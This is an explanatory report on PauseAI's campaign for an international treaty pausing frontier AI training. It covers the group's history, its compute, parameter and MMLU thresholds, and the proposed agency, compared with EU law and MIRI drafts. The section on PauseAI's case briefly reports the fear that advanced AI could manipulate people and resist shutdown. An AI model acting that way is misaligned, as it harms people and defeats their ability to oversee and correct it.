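# PauseAI's proposal for an international treaty pausing frontier AI training

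## What is PauseAI, and what does it ask for?

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to agree to a treaty halting the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, started the group in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Its members protest, write to legislators and try to convince the public that advanced AI could lead to human extinction.

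### Training, deployment and the frontier

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. A program processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until the output is good enough. The number of parameters roughly indicates a model's size. Deployment means putting the trained model to use, whether the company releases it to the public or only uses it internally. A halt to training alone would therefore leave existing models in use.

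A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. A training run's compute is the total number of FLOP it uses. Developers can estimate this total before the run starts, which appeals to people who want to regulate training, because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 but is far behind it now.

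According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, the pause would cover only the largest general-purpose systems, and almost all existing AI would stay legal. In its proposal of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) gave image recognition for diagnosing cancer as an example of a narrow system that the pause would not affect. But the same proposal set the limit at GPT-4, which many models now on sale have surpassed.

### From an open letter to a campaign

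PauseAI took its name and its first idea from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. In it, the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During that time, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

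Nine days later the institute explained its terms in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The call covered training, not products already on the market. Training compute could be used to judge which systems were "more powerful", because most researchers thought it a good proxy. The institute also admitted that the governance work it wanted would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would help build the political will for it.

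Meindertsma put his job running a software company on hold that spring. He told Khatsenkova (2023), in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, that he saw "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine, one that far outperforms people, within a couple of months. That did not happen, and PauseAI is now more cautious about timing. Its FAQ allows for anything from months to decades. By mid-June 2023 the group had nearly 300 members.

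The two demands overlap, even though one was for a six-month pause and the other had no end date. In its letter, the institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if a pause could not be enacted quickly. PauseAI asked for government action from the start. In its press release for a protest in Brussels on 23 May, PauseAI (2023) argued that companies would not voluntarily give up their competitive positions, so governments had to impose the pause, and that governments needed an international summit to do it together.

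The institute's pause would have ended after six months, whereas PauseAI's would end only when a condition is met. The group accepts that this may never happen. The institute could argue that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. This was one of its better arguments, but PauseAI cannot use it to defend an open-ended halt, so it needs those countries to join the agreement.

PauseAI's own list of protests shows that its first was at Google DeepMind in London on 19 May 2023, followed by OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May and Microsoft in Brussels on 23 May. In its plan for the London event, PauseAI (2023) called it "this first protest" and hoped for up to 30 people. Foot (2023), in *Watch out! The robots are coming*, found two campaigners with a banner and a stall of academic papers. Other accounts differ. PauseAI's *About Us* describes the protest outside Microsoft's lobbying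 office in Brussels as the "first public action", and Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, repeated this for Fortune. PauseAI's FAQ places the first protest "right at OpenAI's doorstep" and dates its announcement to 5 May, so the OpenAI protest may well have been the first to be announced.

### The demand

In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI asks for a pause on training general AI systems above a set level "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. A treaty signed by all United Nations member states would impose the pause, and an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and new deployments. PauseAI says such systems should never be trained if nobody finds a way to make them safe. Safety alone would not be enough to end the pause, because the group considers a superintelligence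 too powerful for any single company or country to control.

PauseAI's leaders are less attached to a pause than the group's slogans suggest. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a fundraising post from about June 2026, da Rui and Fournes called the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". Their goal is to prevent a catastrophe, and they would back a better means if one appeared. They chose the pause because they think a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and cannot rally behind a hedged set of policies. They also wrote that PauseAI typically leaves policy writing to other organisations, though with about $1 million a year their hires would include a policy director "to make our asks rigorous". The treaty proposal can therefore be read as a statement of what the campaign wants, with much of the legal and technical detail still to come from others.

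### Why PauseAI wants a treaty

PauseAI's case begins with the fear that people will lose control of AI. It argues that developers who keep building more powerful systems will eventually build one that threatens humanity's existence, though it does not think current models do and expects that most of the next ones will not either. Such a system could outwit and manipulate people and resist attempts to shut it down. In 2023, Meindertsma was particularly worried about software that finds zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security holes that a program's makers do not yet know about, at a time when governments and companies might be connecting AI to power grids and weapons.

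PauseAI bases its claims about the size of the danger on researchers' opinions. Its FAQ cites AI safety researchers' estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome such as extinction, which range from 2% to 97% and average 30%. For AI researchers in general, it cites a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%. PauseAI warns that both samples are probably skewed, because people who fear AI go into safety research and people who expect good things of AI go into AI. The group has not always cited these estimates consistently. In its Brussels press release, it said that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance that superhuman AI would end humanity. A median of 5% means half answered 5% or less, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of answers. PauseAI has used the lower figure more recently. Even a 5% chance of such an outcome would be alarming, so the argument still holds, but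 the press release overstated it.

PauseAI wants a treaty because it thinks a company that stops alone would sacrifice a lot and achieve little. Suppose two companies both think the next generation of models carries some risk of disaster. If one stops, it loses customers, staff and investors, and the risk hardly falls because its rival trains the model anyway. Both companies may prefer that both stop, but they still continue because each keeps its own gains from racing while everyone shares the risk. The Future of Life Institute similarly suggested in 2023 that the laboratories themselves would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue.

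A national law could hold back every company in one country, but that country would still be competing with others. "Nations compete just like companies compete," Meindertsma told Khatsenkova. This is why PauseAI insists on a treaty that includes China, and why it expects China to want one if other countries verifiably stop too. In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI also urged individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately, but it thought it unrealistic for a country to keep pausing "for a long time" while others continued training.

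The coordination argument works for people who would rather see everyone stop than everyone race. Da Rui and Fournes recognise that not everyone fits this description. They describe some company leaders and policymakers as trapped in the race, staying in because they fear things would go worse without them. Others have never heard of the danger and need to be informed. A third group, in their view, knows the risk and will gamble anyway for a chance of winning, and the treaty would have to bind these people against their will.

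A government trapped in the race needs only an assurance that its rivals will stop. A government that thinks the risk is small, or that it will win, would not want a treaty even with that assurance, so others would have to persuade or pressure it. PauseAI makes a strong case that unilateral restraint fails, but it says less about how many of the governments that matter are trapped and how many are keen to race. The prospects of a treaty depend heavily on the balance between the two.

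### Who PauseAI is now

Maxime Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive. He worked for about ten years in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, and then spent two years as an unpaid full-time volunteer, mostly building the French group. Meindertsma chairs the board. PauseAI's legal body is a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, which dates from 13 February 2024 and has charitable status in the Netherlands, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*.

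Until late 2025 about twenty people shared the leadership, and different people attended each meeting. A small paid team replaced them, and PauseAI became a federation. National groups run their own campaigns, raise local issues and start local branches, but each must adopt the same core values, public positions and code of conduct. They use the name under a licence that the global organisation can revoke. The French group, the first to support itself, has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff. The German group has 15 local branches, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026).

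Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI has an organised presence in more than 15 countries, thousands of supporters and volunteers, and about 200 applications to volunteer each month. They were asking for donations at the time, which is a reason for some caution about the vaguer numbers. The country count looks roughly right, since PauseAI's *About Us* page names organisers in 13 countries, including the United States.

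PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, or under $200,000 a year. The Future of Life Institute, whose letter inspired the name, is now the largest single funder, Goldman reports. Da Rui and Fournes estimated that PauseAI needed $300,000 a year just to survive, more than its average spending, and expected the money to run out in October 2026. The national groups, at least, were still active in November. The German group rallied about 90 people in Berlin, and the French group called a march in Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one, as Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*. Hundreds marched in London the same month, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.

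PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded it and runs it from Berkeley, California. The global group's website still lists her among the leaders of its national chapters, but da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI US "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". It also raises its own money. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $200,000 grant for it in *PauseAI US* (2026). Elmore's statements are therefore not evidence of what PauseAI itself demands.

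Stop AI is less closely connected to PauseAI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved with PauseAI, founded it in 2024 to seek a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost any task. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. According to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, PauseAI US organised a protest at OpenAI with Kirchner in February 2024, before Stop AI existed.

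These distinctions drew scrutiny in April 2026, after an attempt to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence. Both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longstanding critic of both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping campaigners for regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

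## Which AI training runs would be banned?

PauseAI's treaty would ban a training run if the planned model meets any one of three conditions. The proposal of 9 October 2024 set these as more than a trillion parameters, more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4". The version of 4 February 2025 kept both numbers but replaced the GPT-4 comparison with an expected score above 86% on the MMLU exam. The campaign's public demand is vaguer. In 2026, da Rui and Fournes described it as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development", without giving a number.

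### Size, compute and capability

Inspectors could check a run's compute against the number of chips and how long they ran. But neither a model's size nor its training compute measures what it can do. According to PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the group added the capability test to catch smaller models that could still be dangerous, since better data, algorithms or ways of running a model can improve it a lot.

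MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It has almost 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The 86% threshold is therefore GPT-4's score rounded down, and the 2025 wording means nearly the same thing as the 2024 wording.

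The exam score is easier to check than whether a model "exceeds GPT-4", which is open to dispute. But MMLU tests only knowledge and some reasoning. PauseAI says it wants to restrict models that can manipulate people, plan strategically and write code, and the exam measures none of these directly. Scores also have little room to rise above the threshold. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so differences between scores mean little once they reach roughly the low 90s.

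The developer also has to forecast the score, which is why PauseAI calls a cap on capabilities "tricky" to enforce. Developers can extrapolate from smaller trial runs, but a company that wants to go ahead has an incentive to forecast a score under the cap, such as 85%.

PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, co-wrote *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which argues that evaluations of a model's abilities should not be the main trigger for a pause, because they miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The paper favors compute because it is objective and lets governments step in before a dangerous ability appears. This does not strictly contradict PauseAI's proposal, which uses the capability test alongside two others, but it suggests that compute was meant to be the main test.

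### What the numbers mean in practice

A rule of thumb links a model's size to its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the program does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce an output. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best model by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, training takes about 120 × parameters² operations.

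| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Under PauseAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (10^9) | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | Agency approval begins at about this size |
| 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 10^25 FLOP | The compute test begins to ban runs |
| 1 trillion (10^12) | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | The size test begins to ban runs |

If every developer followed the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model at the size limit would use twelve times the permitted compute. The compute limit would then ban every model that the size limit bans, making the size limit redundant.

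Companies often train models for longer than the rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run and they pay for the extra training only once. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, for which the rule predicts 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates 3.8 × 10^25 from the model's size and the amount of data Meta used, which is about 39 tokens per parameter instead of 20. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, with 340 billion parameters, is closer to the rule, at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP against a predicted 1.4 × 10^25. At Llama's ratio, a model reaches the compute limit at about 210 billion parameters.

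The size test matters for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has just over a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them at a time. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula, counting only active parameters, gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a third of the compute limit, so the model would have exceeded only the size limit of PauseAI's two numerical limits.

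### The exemption for narrow AI

PauseAI does not define the "narrow" systems that the pause would leave alone. In one version of its page on the risks of a pause, PauseAI says that people would have strong incentives to stretch the definition. In another, it says that a powerful enough narrow model might stop being narrow. For example, an image generator might learn to draw working code, and a very good video model might generate a film of an AI planning a successful takeover. Language models learned a great deal about the world even though developers trained them only to predict the next word.

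PauseAI therefore relies on its three tests, and expects nearly all narrow models to be allowed because they tend to be small. The February 2025 version explicitly defines a general AI model as one that meets any of the conditions, so a system that only generated video would count as general if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

Three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, are probably above the threshold already, according to Epoch AI, which inferred this from their quality and the companies' resources. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models at that scale by mid-2025. Models that read cancer scans are exempt because they are small, and medical models would lose the exemption if they grew large enough.

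Article IV of the draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would let an international agency exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles by a two-thirds vote of its council. The council could then allow a large, harmless model that PauseAI's tests would ban, but industries would lobby it for exemptions. PauseAI's purely numerical tests seem reasonable while so few narrow models are large. They will ban more useful models if narrow models start to need frontier-sized training runs.

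### Runs that would need approval

Separately from the ban, PauseAI wants new training runs "above a certain size (e.g. 1 billion parameters)" to require the agency's approval. By the rule of thumb, training a model of that size takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/83,000 of the compute at which the ban begins. OpenAI's GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019.

Developers could freely train models with fewer than a billion parameters. They would need the agency's approval for models between that size and the ban threshold, and would have to guarantee safety above the threshold. PauseAI does not explain what the agency should look for when deciding whether to approve a training run. It supports having approvals because researchers could learn from "bigger systems if we can assure their safety".

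This is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's claims that almost all existing AI would stay legal and that "most future AI models will remain legal, too". The claim about existing AI is correct, because the ban applies to new training. It would be roughly true even if the ban covered earlier models. Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and its database holds more than 3,700 models, so fewer than 1% reached that threshold. But the 33 included GPT-4o and several versions of Claude and Gemini, which people used far more than most other models in the database.

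The claim about future AI is true only if "legal" includes "legal with a permit". Few developers would object to that description if the agency approved small runs quickly, but if it took months or often refused, most serious language models would in practice be banned until it approved them. The exemption for narrow AI doesn't remove the need for a permit, because PauseAI's approval requirement covers "AI models", not just general ones. A hospital's two-billion-parameter model for reading scans would escape the ban but still need approval.

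The workload would also be large. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were likely above 10^23 FLOP. By the rule of thumb, 10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 29 billion parameters, so the number of models above one billion must be much higher. If Anyone Builds It would leave runs below 10^22 FLOP free of oversight, a threshold about 80 times the compute at PauseAI's approval line. Its draft is stricter at the top, where it normally rules out runs above 10^24 FLOP. PauseAI gives the one billion figure only as an example ("e.g."), and raising it would bring the proposal closer to the FAQ's description.

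### How the line compares with today's models

PauseAI introduced the tests in 2024 to define "more powerful than GPT-4", but they would have banned GPT-4 itself. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the limit. GPT-4 also exceeded the 86% score threshold by a fraction of a point.

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, includes 33 models from a dozen developers, among them Mistral in France, Huawei in China and Saudi Aramco. Epoch AI could not rule out 22 more. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

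The largest runs far exceed the limit. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the limit. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80 depending on investment.

A treaty with these numbers would push new training back to below the level of early 2023 rather than hold it at its present level, so "pause" is a slightly misleading word. A company could keep selling its current, much stronger model but could not train a replacement of the same size unless it could guarantee safety.

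The capability test would ban even smaller training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and needed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula, so it falls below the size and compute limits. But it scored 88.5% on MMLU, so the capability test would have banned it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, can run on a good laptop and scored 85.3%. A slightly better model of that size would be banned. Governments can monitor large data centers, but training runs of this kind are much easier to hide.

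PauseAI could best defend the test by saying that the limit needs a safety margin, since nobody knows at what level the danger starts. That is a reasonable argument for a low limit, though it makes it harder to tell the public that the treaty would affect only "the largest" systems. PauseAI could also say that the test is working as intended, because small models now match what only a giant one could do in 2023. That defence is weaker, because PauseAI also says that GPT-4 was not an existential threat, and it is hard to see why a laptop model with GPT-4's exam results should be one.

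### Progress without bigger training runs

When PauseAI began in 2023, the most obvious way to get a better model was a bigger training run. Developers now have other ways, and critics argue that a limit on training compute would not cover those.

One of them is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers after the main run, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the extra training needed to make a model reason at length can take very little compute and still bring large gains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning, further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

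PauseAI's limit covers FLOP "used for training", so reinforcement learning counts towards it. The proposal doesn't specify whether the count restarts with each run. Suppose a company wants to use 2 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune a model that took 2 × 10^25 to train. If the original training counts, the company cannot adjust the model, even to fix a safety problem. If the count restarts, the new run uses one-fiftieth of the limit, and the company can keep improving its model throughout the pause. The capability test might prevent this, since the model would presumably already score above 86%, but it would then forbid the safety fix too.

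Scher and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by setting a separate limit for further training. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), their proposal bans further training at or above 10^23 FLOP, which would stop the run in the example but allow a run half as large. Of the eight proposals compared in that paper, only theirs has a numerical ban on further training.

A company can get better results from a model without new training by having it write out more intermediate steps before it answers, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away takes only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer. OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss-120b, a larger sibling of the laptop model, show a smaller effect on MMLU, with scores of 85.9% on its lowest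 reasoning setting and 90.0% on its highest. PauseAI's capability test would allow the model on the lowest setting and ban it on the highest, and the proposal does not specify which setting to use.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests combining training compute and compute per answer into one measure, a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of the training compute would count the same if it used ten times as much compute per answer. This measure would be a fairer guide to what a model can do, but it would be harder to base a training ban on, because the developer or the customer can change the compute per answer at any time after training ends.

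The claim that training size no longer matters goes too far, and a training limit would still take away one important source of progress. Letting models reason for longer has so far worked best on top of a large model, and does not remove the need for one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were probably built on models at least as capable as GPT-4o, which was over the limit, although their "mini" versions were probably under it. The biggest training runs were also still growing in 2025.

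But the limit would slow AI progress less than it would have in 2023. Companies would enter a pause with much stronger models, which they could keep improving with better tools and more reasoning. The longer governments wait, the more progress will be possible under the limit.

In reply, PauseAI also supports a pause on ["relevant algorithmic and runtime improvements"](PauseAI), though it accepts that this would be harder to enforce because hardware is easier to trace than software. In the April 2026 version of its proposal, PauseAI still wanted limits on publishing training algorithms and runtime improvements, and cited biosecurity as a field that has restricted dangerous research effectively. Such limits would slow the spread of new methods between companies, but would not affect a company that keeps its methods secret and uses them on its own models, as the largest companies already do.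 This part of the proposal is much less developed than the part about training compute.

### The same number in European law

The European Union also uses 10^25 FLOP, but to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. *Article 51* of its AI Act presumes that models above that line have "high impact capabilities", which puts them in this class. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* adds that developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, which can be while they are still planning the run.

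Developers above the EU's threshold may still train their models, and they can contest the classification (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). If the threshold catches a harmless model, a developer under the EU's rules loses time and money on paperwork, while a developer under PauseAI's proposal could not build the model at all. The accuracy of this rough estimate of danger therefore matters much more in PauseAI's proposal.

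The EU also treats narrow systems differently. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as transcribing speech, is not a general-purpose model. The Commission has to judge case by case whether a model is that narrow, and PauseAI wanted to avoid arguments of this kind.

PauseAI's ban would begin at 10^25 FLOP. Other campaigners for a treaty use that threshold more as the EU does, to trigger oversight. According to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*, Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would require licensing or monitoring from 10^25 FLOP and ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP.

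Any fixed threshold will go out of date, but these two will do so in opposite directions. The EU's threshold is meant to identify models whose capabilities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "match or exceed those of the most advanced models". As the frontier advances, the threshold has to rise to keep identifying the same group. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The Commission can change it without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

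PauseAI's threshold is supposed to keep dangerous models from being built, so it has to fall as developers learn to get more from the same compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise it. When a model matches the previous best performance with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold, with a wide margin because the tests are imprecise. Each reduction would make the treaty harder to enforce because it would also cover smaller developers and cheaper runs.

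## What would the treaty contain, and what would its agency do?

Under PauseAI's proposal of 4 February 2025, an international agency would apply the thresholds that determine which systems the treaty covers. The agency would be responsible for approving new training runs above a certain size, approving deployments, and holding periodic meetings on the progress of AI safety research. The treaty would also require oversight during training runs and forbid any single company or country from controlling a superintelligence.

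By April 2026 PauseAI had named the agency the AI Safety Agency (AISA). PauseAI's British group has made a pause regulated by such an agency its main policy goal, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. PauseAI describes the agency in only a few lines, so it helps to compare its proposal with treaties that others have drafted in full.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of extinction from AI, has published two draft treaties. The first accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a reworked version of it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote a shorter treaty in 2023, built around a cap on training compute. Comparing PauseAI's proposal with these drafts is fair, since da Rui and Fournes name MIRI among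 the organisations whose job is to write the policy that PauseAI campaigns for.

### What the agency would approve

PauseAI doesn't describe how a developer would apply for approval of a training run. In MIRI's first draft, a government reports each planned run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP on the developer's behalf. The government also gives the agency the training code, an estimate of the compute, and supervised access to the data. The run can go ahead unless the agency replies within 30 days, but the agency can extend that deadline as often as it likes.

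A rule like this would reduce the backlog that PauseAI's low threshold for requiring approval could cause, but it would also let dangerous runs through if the agency had too few staff to review applications in time.

PauseAI's proposal has a single line on oversight during training. This oversight matters because a forecast made before a run can be wrong, and a model may gain an unexpected ability partway through. Under MIRI's first draft, the agency could ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and order a halt if they showed worrying capabilities. Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors check that runs use only training methods from an approved list. PauseAI doesn't mention a power to stop a run, without which oversight would achieve little.

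The agency's power over deployment is potentially much broader, because PauseAI attaches no size limit to it. Taken literally, the proposal would require the agency to test and approve every new spam filter, though PauseAI presumably means large general models. PauseAI also doesn't specify whether a company would need approval to use a model internally, or to keep selling one that was on the market before the treaty. If old models are exempt, companies have a reason to rush to release their strongest ones while governments negotiate.

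Miotti and Wasil took the opposite approach, proposing a treaty that would prohibit possessing or using any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, as well as developing one. GPT-4, at roughly 21 times that limit, would become illegal to keep. Their limit is a thousand times lower than the 10^27 FLOP ban Miotti has proposed elsewhere.

The agency's third task would be to hold meetings on safety research. The pause would end only when people know how to build these systems safely, so whoever judges the research would have a lot of influence over how long it lasts. PauseAI doesn't specify who would attend the meetings or whether their conclusions would be binding.

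The agency's three tasks in the 2025 version don't include inspection. PauseAI lists ways to check for secret training runs, such as tracking chips and inspecting data centers, but doesn't assign the work to anyone. Da Rui and Fournes want "a standing body to enforce" the treaty, which suggests they expect the agency to do the checking.

The rule on superintelligence is mostly a prohibition. PauseAI has ruled out a national project, and it doesn't propose putting AI development in the hands of a single international organisation, because this would create a single point of failure. It would leave the question of who should develop AI to multilateral talks after the pause has begun. The 2026 version adds that a large enough coalition of countries could veto a deployment, whoever built the system.

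### How far the IAEA comparison holds

PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has 178 member states, as a good example of a tool for evaluating the safety of the largest AI models, though the IAEA's actual job is rather different.

The IAEA was founded in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and discourage its military use. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and each makes its own agreement with the IAEA on inspections. Inspectors compare the country's records of uranium and plutonium with what they find on site. The IAEA also publishes safety standards, but national regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States, license reactors. If a country cheats, the IAEA's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council,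 but the agency cannot shut down a reactor.

The agency PauseAI proposes could refuse to let a Californian company train a model in California. It would be more like a national licensing office with worldwide authority than like the IAEA. The closest existing body is probably the International Seabed Authority, which grants contracts to explore for minerals on the ocean floor outside national waters. Most governments accepted its authority over seabed that none of them owned, but the United States never joined. Data centers are on national territory and belong to some of the world's most valuable companies, so PauseAI is asking governments to give up considerably more.

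The treaty could follow the nuclear model more closely. National regulators would license training runs under common rules, and the agency would check that they applied the rules properly. Governments would find this easier to accept, but one that wanted to win the AI race could tell its regulator to approve everything, and the agency might find out only after a run had finished. PauseAI thinks that a single run anywhere could eventually endanger everyone. If that is right, it makes sense to require advance permission from a body outside the race. People who think the danger will be smaller, or will emerge slowly, have much less reason to prefer international licensing.

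Existential Risk Observatory proposes a treaty that would give AI safety institutes a larger role. Development would continue until the institutes judged the risks unacceptable, and the treaty would then impose a pause. People who want to stop development would therefore bear the burden of proof, which PauseAI's proposal places on those who want to train. The group sets out its proposal in full in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and summarises it in *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out*.

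An AI agency would also have to inspect the countries leading in AI, above all the United States and China. The IAEA's full inspections, by contrast, apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises accept inspection only at sites they choose to offer.

For verification, Scher and colleagues draw on American-Soviet arms control. Under treaties such as the one on intermediate-range missiles, each side verified the other's compliance for itself. Their agreement relies heavily on American and Chinese intelligence agencies, with an international technical body coordinating the work. This is probably more realistic, because neither government is likely to trust an agency's findings over its own information. It also gives other countries a smaller role than PauseAI wants.

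The IAEA also helps its members use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming, while PauseAI lists no such benefit for members of its agency. Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. Miotti and Wasil would have members cooperate to share the gains from safe AI worldwide. Such benefits could matter more than the pause itself to the many countries that have no frontier developers to restrain. PauseAI described its agency as "similar to" the IAEA in 2025 and, more cautiously, as "inspired by" it in 2026.

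### A treaty that no country could veto

PauseAI originally hoped to achieve a pause through summits. Its *Why we need AI Safety Summits* described a summit as "the only way to achieve a true pause". The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, ended with a declaration by 28 countries that acknowledged the risks of AI. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises and 27 countries issued a statement. Neither summit led to anything legally binding.

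By February 2025 PauseAI had concluded that the summits were not working and that ordinary treaty-making was too slow and too prone to vetoes. It asked for a new process that would involve the United States and China, have buy-in from all countries, move fast, and be "impervious to vetoes by any single country".

The last demand, for a veto-proof process, conflicts with a basic rule of international law. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, as the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms. Whether the process can be veto-proof therefore depends on which stage PauseAI means.

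Negotiators can adopt a text over one country's objection. At the United Nations, 122 countries voted in 2017 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. But none of the nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty doesn't bind them.

The drafters can also choose how many countries must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Miotti and Wasil set the number at two, with the treaty starting 60 days after the second ratification. No single country could then prevent it from taking effect, but two countries without any AI industry could bring it into force without changing anything.

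Any country can refuse to join the treaty. The UN Security Council can impose obligations on countries that object, but it cannot bind the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, against their will because each can veto its decisions.

PauseAI's demand works best after a country has joined, when it can agree in advance to accept majority decisions. In MIRI's first draft, most decisions need only a majority of a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat but no veto.

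Scher and colleagues abandoned this in their later version. Their council would initially have two members, the United States and China. It would act only by consensus, and either member could block decisions of the technical body. They argue that the agreement has to reflect where power lies and will be easier to adapt if fewer countries have to approve each change.

If a treaty needs both the United States and China to work, either can defeat it by staying out, whatever the voting rules. In its first demand, PauseAI can therefore reasonably ask only for a process that no *other* country could block. That would still be useful, because many international negotiations proceed by consensus, and a single government with little stake in AI could delay one for years.

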